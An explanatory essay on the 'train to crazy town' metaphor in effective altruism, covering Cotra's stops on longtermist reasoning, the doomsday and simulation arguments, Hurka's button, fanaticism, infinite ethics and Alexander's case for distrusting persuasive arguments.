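# The "train to crazy town": how far to follow strange arguments in longtermist reasoning

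## Cotra's metaphor and the stop where she got off

The "train to crazy town" is a metaphor for a series of arguments about how to do good, each of which looks valid and leads to a stranger conclusion than the one before. People get off at different stops, often without being able to name a mistake in the argument for staying on. The metaphor comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The practical question is when someone should stop acting on an argument they can find no flaw in.

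Ajeya Cotra came up with the image in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement. The episode, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), came out on 19 January 2021. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that expected to give away billions of dollars. (The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its December newsletter (Coefficient Giving, 2025).) Part of her job was to help decide how to divide money among several very different ideas of doing good, such as helping the poorest people alive, helping farmed animals, or protecting the long-run future. She called these worldviews, meaning bundles of moral commitments, beliefs about how the world works and habits for getting things done.

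### The vocabulary and the passage

To compare options with uncertain results, effective altruists mostly use expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, so it beats a guarantee of saving one. The total view is a claim about which outcomes have value in the first place. On this view adding a happy life makes the world better, in roughly the way that saving a life does, so a larger happy population is a better one. (A rival, the person-affecting view, denies that creating an extra happy person counts as good.)

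Longtermism gives priority to effects on the long-run future. In Cotra's account, longtermists accept the total view, see that the future could hold vastly more people than the present, and conclude that nearly all effort should go into reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. This account is a little narrow, because a longtermist can reject the total view and still want to prevent a permanent dystopia. One listener made this point in a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum and later reported that Cotra basically agreed.

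Near-termism prioritizes people or animals that donors can help now or soon. Cotra was careful not to say that near-termists think the future counts for nothing. Her near-termist colleagues funded Target Malaria, which aims to eradicate malaria and would benefit future generations if it succeeded. But they declined to let one philosophical argument decide everything.

She introduces the train while explaining this difference in temperament. The philosopher leads you to a very unintuitive place, she said, and also wants you to give up every other goal that seemed worth pursuing. "I sometimes think of it as a train going to crazy town," she said. The near-termist side gets off before existential risk becomes the only thing that matters. The longtermist side stays aboard, and "there may be further stops". The passage combines two complaints that don't depend on each other: the conclusion is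 weird, and accepting it leaves no money for anything else.

The short form "crazy train" came later. Carlsmith (2022) titled a section of *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, "Riding the crazy train". In *#152*, another episode of the same podcast (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Wiblin credited the short form to Cotra. Both forms are still used in essay titles, such as *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* by Bentham's Bulldog (2025) and *The train to crazy town* by Chappell (2026). The forum post *When to get off the train to crazy town* adds return trains to the metaphor, since nobody's choice of stop has to be final.

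Joe Carlsmith, Wiblin's guest in the 2023 episode, dislikes the phrase because calling the ideas "crazy" prejudges them. "Train" bothers him more, because it suggests a fixed order of stops and a single destination, and he thinks people can reach these ideas in many ways. Someone who rejects longtermism can still run into the puzzles that lie beyond it. He also thinks a person can learn from a strange argument without acting on it, which the choice between staying on and getting off leaves out. Cotra's sequence is therefore one route among several, but it is useful to follow because the same calculation recurs along it with larger numbers.

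### Animals, then the far future

The route starts from an ordinary charitable aim, helping the poorest people alive. If a donor thinks a chicken's welfare matters 1% as much as a human's, a dollar does more good for chickens once it can help more than 100 of them for each person it could have helped to the same degree. Cotra claimed that animals are so numerous, live in such bad conditions and cost so little to help that a near-termist should spend the vast majority of their effort on them, whether they weight an animal's welfare at 10%, 1% or even 0.001% of a human's. Her claim is much easier to believe at the higher weights than at 0.001%, where a dollar must do 100,000 times as much for animals as for people.

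A donor who accepts this still cares about humans, but the animals outweigh them in the total. This effect is called swamping, and the next stop works the same way.

Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), argued that with very advanced technology the reachable part of the universe could support an enormous population living happy lives. Every year of delay in settling it therefore costs a great many good lives. One might expect him to recommend speed. He recommended safety: for a standard utilitarian, what counts is the probability that the settling eventually happens at all. (Later writers mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss if expansion fails, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

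Cotra put the gap between the future and the present at roughly 10 to 30 orders of magnitude, a factor of at least ten billion. Ordinary doubt about the total view does little to close that gap. Giving the view only a 1% chance of being right divides the factor by a hundred, which still leaves a hundred million at the low end, provided that value under both views can be measured on one scale.

A large future is not enough to make the argument work. A version in which humanity merely lasts a long time on Earth, at roughly today's level of danger, did not convince Cotra and her colleagues that existential risk should come first. To see why, suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. Humanity then survives (1 − r)/r further centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the average to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century whatever r is. The benefit is astronomical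 only if the danger ends. If humanity can reach a state in which the risk is close to zero and N good centuries follow, then removing this century's risk is worth about r × N centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this assumption the "Time of Perils" and argues that longtermism needs it. Carlsmith largely agrees, and he finds the assumption plausible.

To find out whether the safe state was achievable, Cotra read the existing work on settling space and interviewed people who had thought about it. Settlement by biological humans looked doubtful, because they need huge ships, dust can wreck a huge ship at high speed, and somebody has to want the voyage enough to pay for it. The most conservative assumptions that still led to a large, safe civilisation involved uploading human minds into computers and sending the computers. Wiblin suggested that if the odds of this working were 50/50,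 the expected size of the future would only halve, and Cotra agreed. Halving a number with thirty zeros still leaves it enormous, so only a different sort of argument could shrink the estimate substantially.

### The doomsday argument

God flips a fair coin to decide whether to make ten boxes or ten billion. He numbers the boxes from one and puts a person in each. You wake up in a box, walk outside and see that yours is number three. Which way did the coin land?

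The chance of being in box three is one in ten if there are ten boxes, and one in ten billion if there are ten billion. You began at even odds, and your label is a billion times more likely in the small world, so you should now favour the small world by a billion to one.

The doomsday argument replaces the boxes with birth order. Wiblin took the number of humans so far to be about 100 billion. If there will only ever be a trillion of us, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten. If there will be a thousand trillion, it is one in ten thousand. Our early position therefore shifts the odds towards the short future by a factor of a thousand. This penalty grows in proportion to the population. A future a million times larger becomes about a million times less likely, so imagining more people no longer raises the expected total. Cotra took the argument to imply that existential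 risk must be much higher than it looks, and that nobody can do much about it.

All this depends on the self-sampling assumption, the assumption that you should reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who exist in your world. The main alternative, the self-indication assumption, also treats your existence as evidence. Under that alternative, you should favour the big world by a billion to one before you read the label, because it has a billion times as many people. Reading the label then favours the small world by the same factor, so the two updates cancel.

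| Odds of small world to big world | Self-sampling assumption | Self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the label | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 billion |
| After reading "three" | 1 billion to 1 | 1 to 1 |

That seems to avoid the doomsday conclusion, but both assumptions have problems. Self-sampling lets a person draw conclusions about humanity's likely end without examining threats such as weapons or asteroids. Carlsmith adds that it can make someone extremely confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads, for instance when tails would lead to the creation of a vast number of later people. It also requires deciding which "reference class" a person should be treated as randomly drawn from, such as all humans or all conscious beings, and he finds the available accounts of this class mysterious.

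Self-indication is presumptuous in the other direction. If more observers make a universe more probable, one with infinitely many observers starts with an infinite advantage, which no amount of physical evidence for a finite universe can overcome. Cotra extended the argument to say that the most probable infinite universes are those most densely packed with your exact experience. She imagined having "an infinity-to-one update that the world is just tiled with Rob Wiblins" talking to her on Skype. Wiblin concluded from this that he ought to regard the stars as an illusion.

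A listener in Evelyn's thread objected that infinity causes problems for almost everything, so perhaps the self-indication assumption isn't the source of the problem. But Carlsmith gives a finite case that is nearly as uncomfortable. God tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and a million on tails. You wake up alone in a white room and learn this. Under self-indication, you should put the chance of heads at about one in a million, even though your only evidence is that you woke up. Carlsmith accepts this because he thinks self-sampling has worse problems. He also warns that self-indication leads to its own doomsday argument. We see no aliens, so some step between dead matter and settling space must be very hard. Under self-indication, we are more likely to be in a world where many civilisations get as far as we have, and in such a world the hard step is still ahead.

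Cotra leaned towards self-indication too, and admitted that she did so because she wanted to end up with a normal conclusion. That is a weak reason, because it means choosing a premise by where it leads, which is close to what the near-termists had done a stop earlier.

### The simulation argument

Suppose humanity avoids doomsday and has a vast future, with huge numbers of people living as software. That civilisation might use a little of its computing power to simulate its own past, including a planet whose inhabitants seem to be on the brink of settling space. Those simulated people would have experiences like ours. If they greatly outnumber the originals, then anybody having such experiences is probably simulated. This is Bostrom's argument. Riley Harris notes in *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, that it can only be as strong as our belief that simulated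 people outnumber the rest.

Cotra was interested in how the simulation argument changes the ratio between the future life and the present life you can expect to affect. Suppose our century contains E units of conscious life and the vast future contains N. If the future spends a share f of its resources on simulating centuries like ours, there are fN units of simulated present beside the E units of the original, and the chance that you live in the original is about E/(fN). Your actions reach the vast future only if you live in the original. (Simulated Earths presumably stop early, since a full space age would take too many resources to run.) The future life you can expect to affect is therefore N × E/(fN), or E/f. The present life you can affect is E whether or not you are simulated, so the ratio is 1/f, regardless of N. In Cotra's example, a share of 0.1% limits the ratio to 1,000.

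A sceptic might reply that our descendants probably won't run such simulations. If p is the chance that they do, the limit becomes roughly 1/(p × f), which is looser but still does not depend on N. Cotra's example was a future of 10^40 people and a sceptic who gives the whole scenario a one-in-10-million chance, which lowers the ratio from 10^40 to 10 million. (Strictly, the one in 10 million has to be p × f. If it is only p, and f is 0.1%, the limit is 10 billion.) To restore the original ratio, the sceptic must put p × f at around one in 10^40, and it is hard to be that sure of what a civilisation will do with its computers. Cotra suggested that one person in a billion with the tastes of a Civil War re-enactor might be enough for the simulations to happen.

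Brian Tomasik had worked through the same problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), and his version makes it possible to check hers. He puts the value of working on the far future, relative to helping in the short term, at

T × D / (E/N + F)

Here F is the share of future computation used for detailed simulations of planets about to settle space, so it corresponds to Cotra's f. T is how much more a unit of future experience matters than a present one, perhaps because it is more intense. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing such distant events. If T and D are both 1, the ratio approaches 1/F as N grows but never exceeds it. Cotra's limit therefore holds provided that future and present experience count equally and are equally easy to influence. Tomasik guessed 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F, which gives a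 ratio of 10 million, ten times 1/F.

The term p needs one more step, because a sceptic can object that there is a fair chance that nobody runs simulations and I am an original human. In that case the whole future is at stake, so the future still outweighs the present by an astronomical margin. Tomasik allows that this might work for someone who identifies with only one of their copies, but he thinks you should count all of them, since they decide whatever you decide. A kindness done today then also happens in every simulation, so the value of helping now grows along with the value of the future. The self-indication assumption leads to the same limit, because it makes worlds full of your copies more likely. A reader who used that assumption to escape the doomsday argument therefore has little room to reject this result.

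F is the weakest point. If most simulations continue through a space age, the brink-of-space period makes up a tiny part of them, F falls towards zero and the limit disappears. Tomasik answers that short simulations take less computing power and are probably far more common, and that we can't be confident F is so tiny. That seems right, but F remains a guess about what beings we know nothing about would choose to simulate.

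Even taken at face value, the argument weakens the case for longtermism without overturning it. Tomasik expected more careful work to still favor the far future, but by much less than a "future fanatic" would suppose. If the ratio is 1,000 rather than 10^30, someone who believes that aid to living people is 1,000 times more reliable than attempts to steer the distant future can judge the two equally worthwhile, and that belief is not absurd.

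Cotra noted that if we are in a simulation, most of what any action achieves comes through its effect on the simulators, for example through how much of their computing power we use and what they would otherwise have done with it. She wondered whether people in a simulation should want to align artificial intelligence with human goals at all, or with the simulators' goals instead. Beyond this stop she saw infinite ethics, the problem of comparing worlds that contain infinitely many people, and she did not know whether any form of the total view would remain intact once that problem was taken into account.

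### Where Cotra got off

Before this research, Cotra was, in her words, at "my peak astronomical waste fanaticism". She had once found Bostrom's argument really weird, but had then told herself that she was being silly and was just insensitive to scale. After thinking about boxes and simulations, she was less sure that her reaction had been silly. She said that assuming a big world lets in a lot of other bizarre arguments. She gave up the project without publishing it, because a publishable version would have required pursuing these questions far enough to reach definite conclusions.

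She did not go back to near-termism. She told Wiblin that she would live at the stop where one takes very seriously both astronomical waste and the idea that we are in a critical period for existential risk, and that she would probably spend most of her energy on that. She said of the stops beyond her own, "I don't know where they lead." She has focused on existential risk, as she expected. Her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*, lists work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI and, before that, leading her former employer's programme on technical AI safety.

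This offers only modest guidance on where to stop. Cotra got off where the reasoning became weirder than she was comfortable with, and she says that finding this limit humbled her. She had not found an error in the doomsday or simulation arguments. Strangeness alone cannot have been her test either, since she kept working from an argument she called "very weird and bizarre". If discomfort is a good enough reason to get off there, it is hard to see why it would not be good enough one stop earlier. Cotra saw this, and came away with more sympathy for people who had found the previous stop too weird. Carlsmith likewise argues that once longtermists get off somewhere, longtermism no longer looks like an obviously privileged place to have done so.

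Cotra's decision to get off rests on a little more than a feeling. The astronomical waste argument assumes a vast future, and the same assumption gives rise to the later puzzles, so problems further along the line are some evidence against the stop where she stayed. She did not say how much. Wiblin had stopped in about the same place, but because he could not see how more analysis would change what he did. Neither thought everyone should stop. Cotra said she would be interested in funding people to continue working on what might be the most neglected question in the field relative to its importance. She counted at least two people working on it some of the time, which she summed up as "zero people, basically."

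## The case that there is no principled place to stop

Cotra got off the train without a rule that told her to. In 2022 the blogger Sam Atis asked what principle should decide when we get off. Atis stays on longer than most people. He accepts that a surgeon should kill one healthy person if the organs would save five patients. He also accepts the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Other cases did put him off, including one about a button.

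### Hurka's button

Pressing the button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling all the value in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Atis credited the case to the economist Tyler Cowen, who often uses it, but Peter McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, traces it to the philosopher Thomas Hurka.

Each press multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so anyone who maximises expected value should press. The same calculation applies to every later press. After ten presses, expected value is about 1.22 times its starting value, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. If the world does survive, it holds 1,024 times its original value. After a hundred presses, expected value is about seven times its starting value, and the chance of survival is roughly 6 in 10^30.

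One more press always raises the expected value by 2%, so there is no good moment to stop, but someone who never stops is certain to destroy everything. McLaughlin adds that the new worlds appear only when you walk away, so nobody enjoys the gains between presses. A common defence of expected value is that the average result over many separate bets comes close to it. That defence fails here because one loss wipes out every earlier win.

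In January 2022, Cowen put a version of the gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. Their exchange appears in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022) and again in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). Bankman-Fried first quibbled that a second Earth in the same universe might not double the value, since people from the first might have settled it anyway, but then accepted the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play would lead him into nonexistence. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," he replied. (The St Petersburg paradox concerns a game with infinite expected winnings that nearly always pays very little.) His answer is consistent, but it gives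 no reason to judge a gamble like this one by its expected value.

### Cowen's impossibility argument

McLaughlin replies to Atis that there may be no way to get off the train. Atis's cases all start from weighing everybody's interests impartially, and the later ones add no new premise that someone could reject. This is less true of Cotra's stops, because the doomsday and simulation arguments add premises about how to reason from the fact that you exist. Someone can dispute those premises without disputing the ethics.

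To show that the problem is general, McLaughlin turns to a 1996 paper by Cowen, *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* Cowen considers moral theories that have universal domain, meaning they can rank any two options, and that give some weight to utility, or people's well-being. These theories may also give weight to other things, such as rights, fairness or loyalty to friends. Most forms of consequentialism and most duty-based theories fit this description.

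Suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except perhaps utility, and we keep adding utility to B while leaving everything else unchanged. Either B eventually becomes the better option on utility alone, in which case utility has swamped the other values, or A stays ahead no matter how much utility B gains. If A stays ahead, the value of each extra unit of utility must shrink towards zero.

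The value of each extra unit has to shrink quickly. If successive units are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total never exceeds 2, so B can never make up a gap of 10 between it and A. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 10 at the 12,367th unit and B overtakes A. So a theory can discount utility quite heavily and still let it swamp everything else.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion, the other case on Atis's list that McLaughlin quotes, has the same structure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave a version that Matt Ball quotes in *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022). World D holds 10^18 flourishing people. World E holds 10^18 people who suffer horribly, plus some larger number N whose lives are worth living but not good. Suppose a flourishing life is worth 100, a horrible one −100 and a mediocre one 1. World D then totals 10^20, and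 World E beats it once N passes 2 × 10^20. Other values would move the threshold, but the total view always has one. A complete ranking that counts extra lives at all can avoid a threshold only if their value fades so quickly that no number of them is enough to make World E better.

Someone who thinks scale matters can't easily say that each additional life counts for less as the number of lives grows. Effective altruists began by objecting to people who care as much about saving a hundred lives as about saving a thousand, and the astronomical waste argument depends on future lives continuing to count however many there are. If each additional life counts for less, another billion lives will eventually hardly matter. The value of a life would also depend on how many lives there already are, so if the universe is well populated, saving a child on Earth might be worth almost nothing.

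A theory can avoid both results by giving something infinite weight. If killing is infinitely bad, no finite amount of utility can outweigh it. McLaughlin accepts that this avoids Cowen's proof, but he doubts that it helps much in practice. A ban on killing would stop the surgeon, but to stop someone pressing Hurka's button, it would have to cover any choice that puts human life at risk, which would also forbid driving to work.

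Cowen comes close to offering a recipe for further cases, which is to take an obvious choice and add a huge number of tiny amounts of pleasure, pain or probability to the worse option. McLaughlin says that many of the standard problems for utilitarians have this form, though not all. One exception is the experience machine, a device that would give you a pleasant but illusory life. Blocking one case with a special rule therefore achieves little, because someone can build another.

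### Whether moral uncertainty helps

When Cowen raised these points in an interview with William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, MacAskill appealed to moral uncertainty. On his view, if a theory has awful implications, we should lower our confidence in it, give some weight to rival theories and combine them to decide what to do. McLaughlin answers that the combining method is a way of ranking all options, so Cowen's argument applies to it too. As with doubts about the total view, low confidence in utilitarianism does little to reduce its influence on the combined ranking when vastly more is at stake under utilitarianism than under its rivals.

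Two commenters on his essay thought he had overreached. Leonard pointed out that MacAskill's own account, written with Toby Ord and Krister Bykvist, allows for theories that can't be compared on one scale, in which case a theory's enormous stakes don't automatically decide the choice. Michael argued that swamping is a problem for only one popular method, which multiplies each theory's stakes by its probability and assumes that the stakes are comparable. He offered an alternative, variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread across the available options. Suppose B scores a million points higher than A under utilitarianism, and A scores one point higher than B under a rival theory. After rescaling, the two differences are equal, so a person who is 90% confident in the rival theory chooses A.

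McLaughlin replied that such methods escape only where they make no comparison, and that anyone who accepts incomparability between theories has little reason to reject it within a theory. He called accepting only the first "an unstable halfway house". Leonard wasn't persuaded, since the reasons for thinking two theories incomparable may have nothing to do with whether two values are comparable. Michael objected that variance voting does rank every option in any finite set. McLaughlin answered that he didn't think the method could be extended to unlimited sets of options, but he was travelling and gave no proof.

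Michael seems to have the better of this for practical purposes, because nobody ever chooses from an unlimited menu. But variance voting has a serious cost, which he acknowledged. The rescaling depends on which options are available, so adding one that nobody would pick can change the ranking of the others. If a third option would be a catastrophe by utilitarian standards, it stretches the utilitarian scale and makes the difference between A and B look tiny. (Dividing resources among moral outlooks, instead of combining their scores, is another way round swamping.)

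### Riding on

Someone who finds no principled place to stop could decide that there was never a good reason to want one. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) gives the most careful case for this view. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest good you could have for certain and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough that getting it with that probability is better than having the modest good. He finds the claim counterintuitive, and he argues for it without assuming that we should maximise expected value.

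One of his arguments, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, goes by small steps. You can save one life for certain. Somebody offers you a 99.9% chance of saving ten instead, which looks like a good trade. Next comes a chance 0.1% smaller again, of saving a hundred. Each step cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current level and multiplies the prize by ten. After 10,000 steps the prize is 10^10,000 lives and the probability is 0.999^10,000, about 0.005%. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain life you started with, though it almost always saves nobody. Further steps can push the probability as low as you like. (Wilkinson's own version cuts the probability by one part in a million each time and raises the prize much faster.)

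A critic can reject either of two premises. The first, transitivity, is that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. A critic who rejects it can approve of every trade and still prefer the certain life to the final gamble, but will then have circular preferences. The second premise, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for some small proportional cut in the probability. A critic who rejects this must hold that, at some point in the series, no prize, however large, justifies a slightly lower chance. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every theory must be "reckless" in the way Wilkinson defends, "timid" in the way just described, or non-transitive.

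Timidity seems the easiest of these to accept, and Wilkinson concedes that many readers will think so. He then tries to show that it leads to one of two results, both hard to defend. Suppose you hold that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. If you think some such chance is better than curing one headache for certain, you can multiply all the benefits until the headache is worth as much as a life, and your ranking changes although the two choices differ only in scale. If you think no such chance is better, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

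Wilkinson's last argument involves the ancient Indus Valley. The total value of the world includes the lives of people who lived there, and we don't know how well those lives went. Almost everyone accepts that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Wilkinson shows that if our uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot better than the sure thing by this principle. So an opponent of fanaticism may have to choose the long shot while knowing that she would no longer think it better if she learned how those lives went, whatever the answer. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the general principle behind this argument is also inconsistent with fanaticism, which makes it a problem for both sides.

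Wilkinson gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism must be wrong, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This is a fair concern, but it also counts against his stepwise argument, because the support for Minimal Trade-Offs is itself a feeling that a 0.1% reduction in probability is trivial when the prize is ten times larger. His arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but whether these are worse than sacrificing a life for a one-in-10^100 chance is still a matter of judgement.

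### Infinite ethics

Wilkinson's opening example goes further than the stepwise argument. A donor has $2,000, enough to prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Such computers might just possibly allow life to continue for ever. If infinitely many blissful lives are worth infinitely more than one, any probability above zero is enough to favour the research. It is hard to put the probability at exactly zero, because then no evidence could ever change your mind.

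Even someone willing to accept any conclusion now faces a different problem, which Carlsmith has set out at length. Being willing to pursue infinite value doesn't tell you which infinite outcome to pursue. Suppose there are infinitely many people with lives worth +2 and infinitely many with lives worth −1. If you add them up alternately, the total grows without limit. If you add three −1s for every +2, it falls without limit. If you add two −1s for every +2, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. The total depends on the order in which you add up the same lives, so an instruction to maximise it doesn't help.

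Comparing worlds directly, without calculating totals, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two worlds contain the same infinite population. In the first, every fourth person has a good life and the rest have poor ones. In the second, every second person has a good life, including everyone who had one in the first. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, so surely it is better. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many poor ones, so you can pair each person in the first world with someone in the second whose life goes equally well. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two worlds are equally good. We have to reject one of these two principles, though both look about as secure as anything in ethics.

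Carlsmith considers several proposed repairs and finds them all unattractive. The one he likes best compares the value inside an expanding region of space and time, but it implies that pulling an infinite row of happy planets an inch closer together would justify adding any finite number of hellish worlds. The proposal closest in spirit to hard-nosed utilitarianism treats a single slightly happy lizard that lives forever as being as valuable as infinitely many people in paradise.

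He doesn't conclude that the subject is hopeless, and he stresses that it is a problem for everybody, including people who got off the train long ago. Infinite ethics therefore gives no direct reason to prefer an earlier stop, but it does remove the main attraction of staying on. A passenger who accepted horrible conclusions could at least say that the theory was simple, complete and consistent. If nobody can state what the theory implies once infinities come in, staying on may never lead to a theory like that.

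### Giving up universal domain

Cowen and McLaughlin prefer to drop the assumption that a moral theory must rank everything. In the interview with MacAskill, Cowen described utilitarianism as a "mid-scale theory" that is fine for asking whether rent control works or tariffs are a good idea. He thinks it does badly at a smaller scale, on the question of how to live, and at a larger one, when applied to all of nature or an infinite universe.

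This means that as B gains utility, it reaches a stage where neither A nor B is better and they aren't equal either. Utility always counts but never swamps the other values. McLaughlin is a little over 60% confident in something like this view. He would keep utilitarian reasoning as a model useful in some contexts, much as an economist uses a model without believing it describes everything.

MacAskill replied that "we should be more ambitious than that with our moral reasoning". He has a point, since people have often declared a subject beyond systematic treatment shortly before somebody systematised it. McLaughlin answers that ambition doesn't help against a proof. A brilliant mind (he considers a specially trained AI) could advise us which awful implication to accept, but it couldn't remove a contradiction. I think he is right, though MacAskill could still hope that a wiser judge would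 find one of the implications much less awful than we do.

The harder question for McLaughlin is what to do when the theory doesn't rank the options. A foundation can't leave its money in the bank just because malaria nets and the far future are incomparable. Carlsmith describes a related problem. Suppose A-plus is slightly better than A, and neither is comparable with B. You pay a dollar to swap A for A-plus, then swap A-plus for B and B for A, since neither of the last two trades is for something worse. Every step was permissible, but you end up with A again and a dollar less.

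Incomparability also finds support in Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). He argues that nobody can consistently reject every long shot of the kind Wilkinson defends. But he suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt incomplete preferences, which don't always settle whether the long shot or the sure thing is better.

None of this gives Atis the principle he asked for. McLaughlin says there isn't one, and that any rule for when to stop applying a rule would run into the same trouble. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that it can be principled to insist on a line even if there is no principled place to draw it. He also thinks Cowen is wrong to draw the line by size alone, because effective altruists are right that large differences in scale matter, at least when choosing between charities. But he thinks effective altruists lack an account of when this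 kind of reasoning works.

### Rejecting the whole approach

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel sees the same difficulties as a reason never to board the train. In *Why I am not an effective altruist*, he calls the tendency towards repugnant conclusions a poison present in even the smallest drop of utilitarianism. Utilitarians can swallow the poison and accept, for example, feeding a girl to sharks to prevent a vast enough number of hiccups. Or they can dilute it with extra rules about rights, meaning or freedom, which Hoel compares to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. He says that if they dilute it enough, the philosophy amounts to wanting to make the world better, which hardly anyone opposes.

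Hoel's diagnosis is close to McLaughlin's. He argues that goods and evils are only partially ordered, so only some pairs can be ranked, and that no number of hiccups is as bad as a shark attack. He therefore rejects universal domain. He goes further by treating the extreme cases as evidence against the everyday ones. He thinks giving to the most cost-effective charity follows the same logic as moving money from an opera house to famine relief, then from a nature reserve to housing and farms for as many people as will fit.

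The usual reply is that every moral theory gives absurd results somewhere. Ball reads Karnofsky as saying that any starting position leads to conclusions that offend our intuitions, and a strict ban on lying requires you to tell a murderer where your friend is hiding. Hoel answers that the ban on lying causes trouble only if a murderer turns up at your door, whereas the surgeon's reasoning gives you grounds to go out and look for victims. It is fair to judge a theory by how easily it leads to horrors, and this is a better test than whether it ever does.

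But it tests utilitarianism followed without restraint, and Hoel's comparison with physics suggests a milder conclusion. He says utilitarian logic, like Newton's mechanics, works in simple, local situations and fails outside them. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for bridges, but they also have a later theory that shows when it will fail. Ethics has no similar theory, which is why Atis's question is so hard to answer. Hoel also writes that effective altruists "add a lot of good to the world", and he thinks they are right about AI safety and animal suffering.

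## The case for distrusting arguments that seem valid

Someone who can find no flaw in an argument, and no principle for when to stop following it, can still ask how strongly their failure to find a flaw supports the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it is often no evidence at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted with slight edits in 2019), he borrows "learned helplessness", psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure, to describe giving up on judging certain arguments. He thinks most people are right to do this.

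### Velikovsky and his rivals

When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory, including *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of the ancient past. It seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Some were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. If the story of Noah's flood records the end of Atlantis, it can't also record a shift in the Earth's orbit. He had found all of them convincing and most of them had to be wrong, so being convinced was useless as evidence in this field. He now believes the archaeology professors, and a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age wouldn't change his mind even if he agreed that it made sense.

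He calls this the correct Bayesian response, meaning the one that follows from the standard rule for revising probabilities. When an argument convinces you, you multiply your earlier odds on the claim by how likely you were to be convinced if the claim is true, divided by how likely you were to be convinced if it is false. An expert who finds 90% of the arguments for true claims convincing, and 10% of those for false ones, should multiply the odds by nine. Someone who finds 90% of both convincing should leave the odds unchanged.

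Alexander's own list of cases includes the doomsday argument, the simulation argument and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. He has never heard a coherent argument against any of the three or met anyone who lives by them. Reasoning from one's own existence resembles his experience with the cranks. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both look reasonable until you see that the first suggests humanity will end soon and the second suggests the universe is infinite.

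He doesn't recommend helplessness for every subject, and he trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for "99% of people, 99% of the time". He considers doctors sensible to ignore exciting new studies, because between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong and other people have the job of sifting them. His opposite example is terrorists, who are disproportionately well educated and include many engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer has never lost an argument badly enough to learn caution, and so has no defence against a good case for terrorism. He offers no evidence for this guess beyond the education figures.

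If everybody were this cautious, nobody would discover that a basic, widely held belief was false. People who never learn helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but Alexander thinks only they can find such errors and publicise them until normal people start to consider the possibility. He is glad that they exist and that most people aren't like them.

His policy requires something else to rely on, which is harder to find in ethics than in archaeology. Specialists in population ethics disagree with each other, and where they do agree, deferring to them may lead you to accept even stranger conclusions.

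### Declining to play

Alexander ran into this problem himself when he reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a book that argues for longtermism. His *Book Review* (2022) retells the book's case for the repugnant conclusion. World A holds 5 billion people whose happiness is 100, on a scale where zero is neutral. World B adds another 5 billion at 80, at no cost to the first group. That seems better. World C holds 10 billion people at 95, so it is more equal than B and has a higher average than B's 90. Repeating these two steps leads to an immense population whose lives are barely worth living. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that the fact that a theory leads to this conclusion isn't a decisive reason to reject it.

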